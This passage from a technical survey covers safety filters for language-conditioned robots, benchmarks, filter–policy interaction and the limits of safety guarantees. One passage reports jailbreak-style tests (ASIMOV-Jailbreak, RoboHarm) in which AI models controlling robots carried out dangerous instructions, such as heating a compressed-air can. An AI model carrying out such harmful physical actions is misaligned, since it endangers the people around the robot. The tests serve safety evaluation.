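This method can only handle places to avoid. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, added speed limits and minimum distances. GPT-4o turns each instruction into a short form with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. "Be extra careful near the stairs" might become a distance of 1 metre and a speed of 0.3 m/s. The robot obeys if it is either far enough away or slow enough, so one can write the safety margin as

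$$\max\big(d_{\text{stairs}}-1,\;0.3-v\big).$$

At 0.6 metres and 0.5 m/s the margin is −0.2, so the robot is breaking the rule. If it slows to 0.2 m/s, the margin rises to +0.1.

In a small test of 60 attempts with 12 instructions, GPT-4o filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other 8 times. A person can also read the form and correct it, which isn't possible with the weights of a neural network.

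A predictive filter enforces the rules by simulating randomly sampled action sequences and scoring each by its smallest margin. Random sampling can miss a safe sequence, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not formally guarantee continued safety. The table gives results from their simulations.

| Type of rule | Runs | Obeyed the spoken rule | Also reached the goal safely | Same, with an obstacle-only filter |
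|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath something | 25 | 100% | 92% | 52% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Slow down near something | 30 | 93% | 90% | 10% |
| Several rules together | 15 | 93% | 73% | 20% |
| Vague warning | 10 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

When warnings were vague, such as "Fruits can fall from the trees", the robot always obeyed them but often failed to reach its destination. In half of those failures, the perception system marked too much of the scene as forbidden. In the other half, the filter kept overriding the planner.

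In simulation, the robot had noise-free sensors and access to its exact position. In a cluttered office, a real TurtleBot was given the instruction "Don't go under the standing desk", and it went around the desk and reached its goal. With a filter that only avoided obstacles, it drove under the desk. With Santos and colleagues' way of marking objects, so much of the floor was off-limits that the robot ran out of time.

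### Hazards that nobody mentioned

A warehouse visitor who sees a line of traffic cones knows not to walk between them. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system designed to let a robot draw such conclusions without a specific instruction. CORE receives only general guidance, such as to follow pedestrian social norms.

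While the robot drives, a vision-language model processes camera images and lists safe and unsafe regions using four relations: on, near, around and between. It might list the floor as safe and the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe. A second network finds these objects in the image, and the system projects the regions onto a floor grid with 20 cm cells. The system counts the safe and unsafe observations for each cell and treats the cell as safe if at least half of them were safe. A CBF then keeps the robot inside the safe cells.

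In 30 of 60 simulated runs, the goal would have led the robot into danger. CORE prevented 28 of these violations. A version that wrote its rules before observing the scene prevented 5, and an obstacle-only filter prevented none. CORE failed three times across all 60 runs, twice because the model detected the hazard too late and once because the system put a region in the wrong place. The CBF never failed to enforce a correctly placed rule.

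On a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs. One failure came from a rule that was too restrictive, and the other three came from objects that the system misidentified or located incorrectly. Real depth measurements are noisier than simulated ones, which makes it harder to apply a correct rule to the right location.

The model takes about 4 seconds per image, so a robot driving at 0.5 m/s covers 2 metres between answers. A sign that is hard to recognise in one image will probably be hard to recognise in the next, so a second image is unlikely to reduce a miss rate of, say, 15% to the roughly 2% expected if errors were independent. Ravichandran and colleagues allow for this by using cautious detection probabilities, and calculate that at least 90% of trips will be safe. This agrees with the 93% success rate on dangerous tasks in simulation, but the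 calculation depends on detection probabilities that they estimated from images of their own test scenes.

### Adding a barrier to a VLA model

A VLA model takes instructions in ordinary language, so a user can add a safety rule such as "don't knock over the milk". According to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), such additions can have little effect on the model's actions if its training data contained nothing similar.

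*VLSA* introduced the SafeLIBERO tasks and a method called AEGIS, which leaves the VLA model unchanged and corrects its output. A separate vision-language model receives the instruction and an image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way. If the task is to pick up a black bowl, the answer might be "red milk carton". The instruction is important because a filter that treated the bowl as an obstacle would prevent the arm from picking it up.

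An object detector then finds the carton, and depth cameras supply its 3D points. AEGIS encloses these points in the smallest ellipsoid that fits, puts another ellipsoid around the gripper, and uses the distance between the two ellipsoids to build a CBF. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, a small fraction of the time the VLA model takes.

With full movement of the gripper, the share of runs without any collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. Fewer collisions probably helped the arm succeed, because a toppled obstacle can block its view of the target. But on the longest tasks, task success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The real-robot trials appear only as videos, without counts.

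The arm still hit something in almost a third of the simulated runs, even though AEGIS has a proof that the gripper never touches the obstacle. The proof assumes that AEGIS has picked the right object and that both ellipsoids enclose everything they should. To remove stray measurements, AEGIS discards the 20% of points furthest from the object's centre. If the points lay evenly along a 30 cm bottle, this would remove 3 cm from each end, and the gripper could then hit the neck. AEGIS also protects only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can hit an obstacle that the gripper avoids.

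### A safety critic that takes a sentence as input

AEGIS has a separate component for each stage, and each component needs a rule stated in geometric terms. Latent safety filters don't need geometric rules, but they normally enforce one fixed rule. AnySafe lets the user choose the rule with a picture, and the method from Tabbara and colleagues lets the user choose it with a sentence.

Their filter takes its input from $\pi_{0.5}$, the same VLA model that AEGIS corrects. One part of this model combines the camera images, a sentence and the robot's joint readings into a long list of numbers. The researchers average these into a shorter list $z$ and train a critic $Q(z,a)$ with the discounted reachability equation. Because $z$ depends on the sentence, the same movement towards a milk box can have a low value after "avoid the milk box" and a high value after "avoid the wine bottle". If the nominal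 action scores too low, the filter samples alternatives and picks the acceptable one closest to the nominal action.

This single filter was compared with a set of separate filters, one per rule, on simulated tasks. Every filter in the table worked from images, and each result comes from 50 scenes.

| Task | Result | No filter | Separate filters | One filter with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
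| Move a block | Hit a forbidden object | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| | Delivered the block | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wipe a table | Hit a forbidden object | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks | Grasped only the correct blocks | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| | Finished the stack | 0% | 34% | 52% |

A single filter can therefore represent several rules about as well as separate filters can, except in the wiping task. But it still allowed a collision in almost half of the block-moving runs. In the wiping task, with either kind of filter, the arm removed almost no dirt and still hit forbidden objects most of the time. The images are part of the problem, since a version that received exact object positions reduced collisions during wiping to 48%.

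To find out whether the filter was following the sentence or just avoiding everything, Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm towards a forbidden object in some runs and an allowed one in others. In the block-moving task, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the allowed one in 74%. With objects the filter had not seen in training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared. Blocks in new colours were less of a problem. With three blocks, the arm still grasped only the correct ones in 82% of runs, but with four the rate fell from 64% to 44%.

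Each new rule put a different object into a familiar pattern, such as "avoid the …". The tests don't show whether the filter could handle a new kind of rule, such as "keep the cup upright".

### Vision-language models as judges of failure

Tabbara and colleagues labelled this critic's training data using distances measured in the simulator, which aren't available in a real kitchen. A vision-language model could provide the labels instead, by judging whether an image shows a broken rule. They tested eleven such models on 250 images with a violation and 250 without one. A violation meant that a forbidden object had moved, tipped or spilled, or that something had touched it. The table gives six of the results.

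| Model | Failures detected | False alarms on safe images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 5.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% |

Gemini had the highest overall accuracy, 75.8%, but missed more than 40% of failures. Five of the eleven models detected fewer than 10% of failures. Half the images were safe, so a model that never reported a failure still had an accuracy of 50%.

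Failures are much rarer in ordinary use, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If 1 image in 100 showed a failure, Gemini's rates would produce about 56 correct alarms and 475 false ones per 10,000 images. The test may also be harder than it sounds, because a single image doesn't always show whether somebody has moved an object. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the models could help label training data but aren't reliable enough to define the failure set of a running filter.

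### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

A *robot constitution* is a written list of rules that developers give to the language model that chooses or checks a robot's tasks. Google's AutoRT, a system for collecting robot data, had an early one. According to the news site OODA Loop, the rules required the model to avoid tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Google ran AutoRT on 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months. The robots also stopped if the force on their joints passed a limit, and human operators had a physical off switch.

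Unlike the filters above, a constitution contains no distances or speeds. It can lead the model to refuse a task, but it can't correct an arm's path once the task has begun.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a dataset for testing the language models used in robots. It contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, partly based on hospital injury reports. The researchers also generated constitutions automatically from such data. The best of these achieved an alignment rate (a measure of agreement with human judgement) of 84.3% and outperformed both human-written constitutions and no constitution at all. This may be because injury reports include accidents that people writing rules wouldn't think of.

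Google DeepMind has since added two tests. ASIMOV-Agentic came out with the Gemini Robotics 2 model. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* describes it as a test for detecting whether a command will lead to harm. ASIMOV-Jailbreak came out on 10 November 2026 and contains disguised dangerous requests.

Two news reports give different scores for this newest test. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) gives 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, and 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. In both, the newer model refuses far more of these requests. Both pairs of scores come from Google, and Infobae notes that nobody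 outside the company has verified its figures.

RoboHarm, a separate test, suggests that current models can still carry out undisguised dangerous requests. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* reports results for three models controlling the same two-armed robot. Each model received five dangerous instructions, each repeated 20 times. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 of its 100 instructions on safety grounds and completed 34. GPT-6 Astra refused 2 and completed 60. MolmoAct2, which has no way to refuse in words, completed only 6, probably because it was less capable.

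All of Claude's refusals concerned stabbing a baby doll. It heated a can of compressed air in 16 of 20 attempts, so its ability to recognise danger seems to have varied greatly with the type of hazard. Each instruction had only one wording, and Gemini 4 Argon wasn't tested, so these results don't contradict Google's.

### Why a sound filter can't repair a wrong rule

Let $F$ be the set of states that a person considers failures, such as those in which a laptop is damaged, and let $\hat F$ be the set that the robot builds from language and images. A sound filter keeps the robot out of $\hat F$, but this guarantees that the robot avoids $F$ only if $\hat F$ contains all of $F$.

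Suppose the laptop covers the desk from 60 to 90 cm, and a harmless wooden tray covers it from 95 to 115 cm. The table shows what a perfect filter does when the arm tries to carry the cup over each of two points.

| What the system got wrong | Forbidden stretch | Cup at 65 cm, over the laptop | Cup at 105 cm, over the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60–90 cm | stops it | allows it |
| Missed the laptop | none | allows it | allows it |
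| Invented a rule about the tray | 60–90 and 95–115 cm | stops it | stops it |
| Put the laptop 20 cm too far along | 80–110 cm | allows it | stops it |

In the last row, the cup is directly over the laptop while the filter calculates a margin of 15 cm. The filter would log no violations, as in Brunke and colleagues' experiment. A faster optimiser or a stricter CBF would not fix this error, because it would only enforce the same wrong boundary more exactly.

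A missed hazard is usually the most dangerous of these errors, because no later step detects that a rule is missing. If a language model has an independent 1% chance of missing each rule and a scene needs five, about 5% of scenes will lack at least one, however good the filter is. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer removes some random errors, but it doesn't help if the model consistently fails to recognise a hazard, as Claude seems to have done with the compressed-air can.

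Invented rules mostly waste time, though they can also leave the robot with no permitted path. A person can spot them if the system presents its rules in readable form, as Feng and colleagues' does. Santos and colleagues' failure set only grows, so a false detection stays in it, but in CORE's grid later observations can outweigh an early mistake.

When the rule is right but the location is wrong, a wider margin can help. Extending the misplaced no-go zone by 20 cm on each side would cover the whole laptop, but it would also keep the robot out of 70 cm of a 1.5-metre desk. The designer needs to know how large the location error can be to choose the margin, and a margin doesn't help if the system never detects the laptop.

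Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone. The physical safeguards can work even if the language model's interpretation of the scene is wrong. For instance, a limit on joint force doesn't depend on objects being labelled correctly, so it can still soften a collision with a person the camera system failed to detect. But it can't prevent a robot from spilling water on a laptop, which takes almost no force.

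## How safety filters affect the policies they correct

Engineers often design a safety filter and the nominal policy separately. But every correction changes what the robot observes next and can push the robot into situations that the policy's training data don't cover. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *distribution shift*.

### How one correction leads to the next

Suppose the arm learned to carry cups from 200 recordings, and in all of them the cup crosses the desk within 3 cm of the same straight line. Someone then puts a laptop on that line, and a control barrier function (CBF) filter keeps the cup out of the space above the laptop.

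1. The cup reaches the edge of the forbidden space at 20 cm/s, at an angle of 30° to the edge. The filter removes the 10 cm/s that would carry it over the laptop, and the cup slides along the edge at about 17 cm/s.
2. The cup is soon 10 cm off the line. No recording shows the desk from there, so the policy's next action is little better than a guess.
3. The policy may steer back towards the line, as it would after a small deviation. The filter blocks this too. If the two keep alternating, which engineers call *chattering*, the cup jerks back and forth and the water may slosh over the rim.
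4. If the policy steers straight at the edge, the filter removes the whole motion and the arm stops. The camera image no longer changes, so the policy may keep proposing the same action, and the arm stalls.

The filter enforces its rule correctly at every step, but the cup never arrives.

### Braking without leaving the path

One remedy is to change only the timing of the robot's motion. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a filter, PACS, for *diffusion policies*, which generate a short sequence of actions by refining random numbers step by step. PACS computes a smooth path through the whole sequence. Then, like Thumm and Althoff's filter, it checks up to 1,000 times per second that the arm could stop along its path before a person could reach it. If it couldn't, the arm brakes and continues once the way is clear.

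If the seated person reaches across the desk, the robot arm holding the cup waits on its usual path, then passes through the same positions as it would have without the filter, only later. The slow motion could still differ from the training data of a policy that takes the arm's speed as input, so Römer and colleagues gave the policies on the real arm only camera images and joint angles.

The safety filter PACS was tested on a Franka arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Each policy had 30 runs per task. Average success was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. Every unfiltered run broke the safety rule at some point, meaning that the arm moved too fast when it could have come into contact with the person, not that it hit anyone. No filtered run broke the rule. On the sorting task, success was 43% with a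 CBF filter that pushed the arm away from the person and 80% with PACS.

In simulation, the gap was even larger, at 4% against about 70% for PACS. An ordinary controller with no safety checks succeeded in 91% of these runs. Römer and colleagues attribute PACS's lower score mainly to converting the policy's commands into joint angles. Braking didn't lower the score, since success was also 70% with the same path planner and the checks turned off.

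Waiting works only if the obstacle moves away. A person's arm usually does, but a laptop does not, so the robot would hold the cup in front of it indefinitely. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and left stationary ones to future work.

### Recording more than one way to do the task

A robot that may have to leave its usual path can be trained on other paths too. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this with two VLA models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5, and a CBF filter based on the one in *VLSA*. A Franka arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. Each policy learned from 200 recordings per task. In the baseline set, all 200 showed direct paths. In the second set, 150 showed curved and offset paths with no obstacle. In the third, 150 showed several ways around an obstacle.

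The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm finished the task without a collision.

| Recordings | Filter | Sponge, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct paths | on | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle | on | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways round an obstacle | on | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

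Without the filter, $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on direct paths closed the drawer in 45% of runs, though it hit the obstacle every time. The filter prevented all collisions but reduced success to 5%. Training on varied recordings instead raised success with the same filter to 75%. The total number of recordings was the same, so the improvement came from their variety.

Huang and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing how often the robot visits each state. Let $p_0$ be the visiting frequencies in the direct recordings, $p_\nu$ those in the varied ones, and $p_S$ those of the robot with its filter on. If TV is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies, and a share $\beta$ of the recordings is varied, then

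$$\mathrm{TV}\big((1-\beta)p_0+\beta p_\nu,\;p_S\big)\le(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_S)+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_S).$$

Suppose the desk has a left, a middle and a right lane. The direct recordings use only the middle lane, the varied ones use each lane a third of the time, and the filtered arm splits its time equally between the left and middle lanes. The distance from $p_S$ is 1 for the direct recordings, 2/3 for the varied ones and 1/2 for a mixture with $\beta=3/4$.

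The inequality guarantees an improvement only if the varied recordings are closer to $p_S$ than the direct ones are, which nobody can check beforehand. The inequality also uses a fixed $p_S$, although a retrained policy will move differently and trigger different corrections.

The experiments are better evidence than the inequality. Training on either kind of varied recording also worked better than training on direct ones, by at least 20 percentage points, when the obstacles had new sizes, shapes or positions. Variety in one task even helped with another. After Huang and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 100 direct recordings of the drawer task and 100 recordings of ways round an obstacle in the sponge task, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs.

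These policies still need the filter. Without it, the sponge policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs, and the one trained with obstacles in the way avoided them in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. The first policy had never seen a blocked path but did at least as well as the second, so it may often have avoided the obstacle just by taking a curved path.

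### Telling the policy about the constraint

Varied recordings help a policy after a correction, but the policy still can't predict when one is coming. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten et al., 2026) studies this problem in humanoid robots whose policies follow a prescribed motion. If the motion goes through an obstacle, the filter holds the hand back, and the policy responds to the growing tracking error by pushing forward again. This conflict can also upset the robot's balance.

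Their method, CoFiT, continues the policy's training with the filter on and gives the policy a short description of the nearest constraint. A CBF filter already computes a condition of the form

$$v^{\top}a+\beta\ge0,$$

where $a$ is the action, $v$ is the direction in which a change of action helps most, and $\beta$ here is the margin if the action is zero. For the wheeled robot at 1.5 metres from the wall and 1 m/s, with $\alpha=1$, the condition is $2b-0.5\ge0$. The policy would receive these numbers, scaled so that $v$ has length 1, which gives $b-0.25\ge0$. It could then brake at 0.25 m/s² by itself. CoFiT also supplies the barrier's current value and how fast it is changing, along with a history of recent constraints and corrections. In tests, neither $v$ nor $\beta$ helped when supplied alone, but together they reduced violations substantially.

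The training also penalises large corrections, proposals that break the condition, and cases where the filter has to relax its limits. Mohnot and colleagues applied it to two existing motion-tracking policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, in simulated household scenes. The table shows the share of time the robot spent inside a forbidden region with the filter on.

| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
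| Without the filter | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| With the filter | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| With the filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| CoFiT, which adds the penalties | 1.7% | 11.3% |

For TWIST2, training with the filter on helped much less than giving the policy information about the constraint. Violations remained partly because the filter may relax its limits when it finds no valid command.

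A real Unitree G1 had to reach towards a point inside a forbidden sphere around a basketball. CoFiT was compared with further training without the filter, in ten trials each. For TWIST2, violation time was 46.9% without the filter and 8.1% with CoFiT. Operators had to stop the robot in five of the baseline trials because it was thrashing violently, but in none of the CoFiT trials. For SONIC, violation time fell only from 7.6% to 5.2%, which could be due to chance, while the average tracking error rose from 5.5 to 12.2 cm. These trials didn't include a policy trained with the filter but without constraint information, so they can't show which part of CoFiT made the difference. The robot also received the ball's position from a motion-capture system, which a home wouldn't have.

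Mohnot and colleagues don't expect CoFiT to get around an obstacle that blocks the whole route. It adapts a motion locally, so an arm carrying a cup might lean around the corner of a laptop, but it would need a planner or varied recordings to choose a route on another side of the desk.

### Cooperating with the filter or leaning on it

Training with the filter on exposes a policy to the corrections it will receive in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says its method depends critically on using the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims to prove that a policy trained under a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, even if it has no information about the filter. The proof concerns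 performance after unlimited training, which helps explain its apparent conflict with CoFiT's results. CoFiT's policies trained for a limited time and, without the extra information, had no way to locate the obstacles.

A policy can also learn to rely on the filter for safety. Suppose the filter makes the wheeled robot brake at 0.25 m/s² whenever the policy proposes less. Proposals of 0, 0.1 and 0.25 m/s² all produce the same motion and the same reward, so the reward doesn't teach the policy to brake. If someone later removes the filter, the robot may drive into the wall at full speed.

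Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found evidence for both effects with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. They used a predictive safety filter, started each training run from a state the filter could keep safe, and subtracted a penalty for corrections from the reward:

$$r-\alpha\,\|u_{\text{proposed}}-u_{\text{filtered}}\|^2.$$

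The wheeled robot would now receive a penalty of $0.0625\alpha$ for proposing no braking and no penalty for proposing 0.25. The table gives the drone's average return, out of a possible 250.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter on, $\alpha=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter on, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
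| Filter on, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter on, $\alpha=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that performed best with the filter on, trained at $\alpha=1$, could hardly fly without it. At $\alpha=10$, removing the filter left the average score unchanged but raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50. Without the filter, every policy also broke the constraints, though less often at higher $\alpha$, so a good score without the filter doesn't show that the policy has become safe.

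Training with the filter also reduced violations during training from at least 67% of time steps to about 0.2%, but each step took about five times as long. On a real Crazyflie drone with the filter on, the policy with $\alpha=1$ scored 316, compared with 264 for a policy trained with neither the filter nor a penalty. A policy trained with just a simple penalty for violations scored 312, so on this easier task most of the benefit didn't require the filter during training.

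Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' results favour training the policy with its safety filter if the robot will always use that filter. But the policy and filter are then no longer fully independent, so an engineer who installs a stricter filter may also have to retrain the policy. If the filter fails in use, the robot has to rely on a policy that may never have learned to brake.

### When the operator is a person

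People also have to adapt to a filter that changes their actions. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) studied 83 people in a car-racing simulator. 29 drove with a filter that took over completely at the last moment, 29 with a smoother one, and 25 with none. Everyone was told that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help wouldn't explain a difference between the groups.

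Both filters used the same learned safety value. The smoother filter chose the action closest to the driver's among those that kept at least 70% of the current value, as LatentCBF does for a robot policy. Arrows on the screen showed each correction. Participants drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with either their assigned filter or no filter, then five more minutes without help. The researchers recorded crashes and departures from the track, measured how far the filters changed the drivers' inputs, and asked participants about confidence, control, smoothness and satisfaction.

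The smoother filter nearly eliminated failures, reducing them significantly compared with driving without help. The reduction came from cars leaving the track less often, as collisions with the other car didn't fall significantly. The smoother filter was active more often than the last-moment filter (30.3% of the time against 19.7%), but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305). Drivers reported significantly more control and satisfaction with the smoother filter, so the size of corrections may matter more to people than their frequency.

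Oh and colleagues also conclude that the smoother filter didn't reduce participants' sense of control compared with no filter. The unassisted group gave the highest average rating for control. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with fewer than 30 people per group, the study could have missed a modest loss. The simulator also didn't physically move, so the smoothness ratings don't show how the corrections would feel in a real car.

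In the final session, which had no filter, both groups that had previously driven with one became slower on average, while the unassisted group kept improving. These differences weren't significant either, but they could mean that drivers had relied on the filter instead of learning when to brake.

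## What a safety guarantee for a learned controller covers

Several of the filters described so far come with a proof that the robot stays safe. The proof concerns a mathematical model, and it applies to a real robot only if five things are true. The constraint must capture the rule people care about, the model's limits must include the way the robot really moves, the sensors must report the state within a known error, the computer must finish on time, and the software must meet the conditions of the theorem. Brunke and colleagues make the general point in their 2021 review that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure of the formal problem.

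### Where the argument can break

Suppose an engineer claims that the wheeled robot, driving at up to 1 m/s, never hits a wall. A filter with perfect information would have to start braking 1 metre from the wall. The engineer adds an allowance to this distance for each source of error.

| Allowance | Distance |
|---|---|
| Stopping at exactly 0.5 m/s² | 1.00 m |
| Brakes up to 10% weaker than that | 0.11 m |
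| Distance readings wrong by up to 5 cm | 0.05 m |
| Up to 0.1 s between measuring and braking | 0.10 m |
| Total | 1.26 m |

If the filter brakes at 1.26 metres, the claim holds for every combination of errors within these limits, but it can fail outside them. On a wet floor, for example, the robot might slow at only 0.3 m/s². It would then hit the wall at about 0.5 m/s, even with a perfect sensor and no delay. A margin for wet floors would raise the total to 1.82 metres, which may be too much for a narrow corridor. The engineer could instead have the robot brake briefly while it is still several metres away and measure how quickly it slows. Testing at 1.26 metres would be too late, and a test on dry floor doesn't detect a wet patch further on.

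Some sensor errors are too large for any practical margin to cover. For example, a laser rangefinder can miss a glass wall because the beam passes through it. A second sensor that works differently, such as an ultrasonic one, can help detect the wall. A theorem that assumes a known state does not cover state estimation, which is often the hardest step for a robot that works from camera images.

Timing matters because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the robot and its surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation. If another program delays the filter for half a second, the wheeled robot travels 50 cm. A common remedy is a *watchdog*, a separate timer that triggers a fallback if no new approved command arrives in time. This works well for Thumm and Althoff's arm because it always has an approved stop ready. A drone can't just switch off its motors, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre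 such as landing, which also requires working sensors.

Even when the robot stays within all these limits, the original proof doesn't apply if the software differs from what the theorem describes. For example, Tearle and colleagues softened the constraints, and Koller and colleagues picked the confidence multiplier by hand.

Of the premises behind a safety guarantee, mathematics can help least with the constraint itself. A proof that a robot stays clear of walls remains valid even if the robot drives down a staircase. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its requirements, from *validation*, which checks that it meets the user's needs. A theorem can contribute only to verification. Validation requires people who know the building to list its hazards, and later a record of near misses to find the ones they forgot. A rule written by a language model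 also needs validation, since the model may have missed a hazard.

If each of the five premises holds in at least 99% of runs, all five hold together in at least 95%. The theorem does not cover the remaining runs, though the robot may still be safe in some of them. For example, a weak brake does no harm if the robot never needs to brake hard.

### A theorem, a bound and a test result

People may use the word "guarantee" for claims with very different kinds of support. Here are three about the same robot.

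| Claim | Support | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never hits the wall if all errors stay within the limits above | theorem | the limits being right |
| In at least 95% of new measurements, the distance error is at most 5 cm | probabilistic bound | new measurements resembling the old ones |
| The robot did not hit the wall in 300 runs | test result | nothing, but it describes only those runs |

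In their survey of long-horizon manipulation, Kim and colleagues similarly sort the evidence into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. They find formal support weak for long tasks that involve a lot of contact. Household robots mostly do such tasks, but the filters with the strongest proofs are mostly for keeping a robot at a distance from obstacles.

Researchers often combine these kinds of support. If a theorem assumes an error limit of 5 cm, for example, and the evidence for that limit is a probabilistic bound, the combined claim is also probabilistic.

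### Conformal prediction

AnySafe used conformal prediction to decide when two images show the same failure. Conformal prediction uses a set of measured errors to bound the next one, without assuming that errors follow a normal distribution.

Suppose a network $f$ estimates the distance to the wall from a camera image $x$. The engineer collects $n$ images that the network did not train on, measures the true distance $y$ for each, and computes the errors $|y_i-f(x_i)|$. The bound $q$ is the $k$-th smallest of these errors, where

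$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil .$$

For a new image, the method then promises that

$$\Pr\big(|y-f(x)|\le q\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

With 199 images and $\delta=5\%$, $k$ is 190. If the 190th smallest error is 5 cm, the engineer can allow 5 cm for sensor error. The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 190. This holds however accurate the network is, although a less accurate network makes $q$ larger.

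Guaranteeing a very low failure rate takes a lot of data. With 199 images, the engineer can guarantee a bound that holds at most 99.5% of the time, by using the largest of the 199 errors. To guarantee that a new error exceeds the bound at most once in a million measurements, the engineer would need 999,999 images with measured distances.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets and over situations. For one particular set of 199 images, the true coverage usually lies between about 92% and 98%. Coverage also varies between situations. If the bound always holds in good light but only half the time against a bright window, and one image in ten faces the window, the overall coverage is still 95%, but a robot that works beside the window all day gets much less. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025)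 addresses this weakness with a learned score that takes the context into account, so that the intervals widen in difficult scenes and shrink in easy ones. The method keeps the overall coverage guarantee, which is still an average.

A per-image error bound, like a per-step probabilistic constraint, doesn't cover a whole run. To cover a whole run, the engineer can record the largest error in each run and apply the method to those values. Each run then counts as one example, so the engineer needs 199 runs instead of 199 images.

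The most serious difficulty is that exchangeability fails when conditions change. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) analyses how much coverage can be lost when this happens. Its guarantee concerns the states in which a policy makes errors, and the possible loss depends only on how far the distribution of those states shifts. A standard measure of this shift is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If coverage was 95% and the distance is 0.1, coverage is still at least 85%. Starting the robot further from obstacles may not affect coverage if the policy still makes its errors in the same places.

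If the engineer can limit the change beforehand, a wider error bound can allow for it. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that applies such widened bounds to a predicted path. The safety rule is a formula in *signal temporal logic*, a language for conditions on how measurements change over time, such as "always stay at least 20 cm from the wall". The monitor computes the smallest safety margin within the bounds and triggers an override if that margin is negative. If the predicted closest distance is 23 cm and the error bound is 5 cm, the robot could come within 18 cm of the wall, which is below the 20 cm limit, so the monitor triggers the override.

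However, the allowance can be too small. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) reports case studies in which neither the ordinary method nor the widened one had its assumptions met, and nearly all settings missed the 90% coverage target. To keep that target, the widened method could tolerate a distance of less than 0.1 between the old and new distributions, but the real distance was greater in every case, even for data that the researchers had classed as familiar. The result is consistent with the theorem, but it suggests that robot engineers shouldn't assume its conditions hold.

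### How much a clean test record shows

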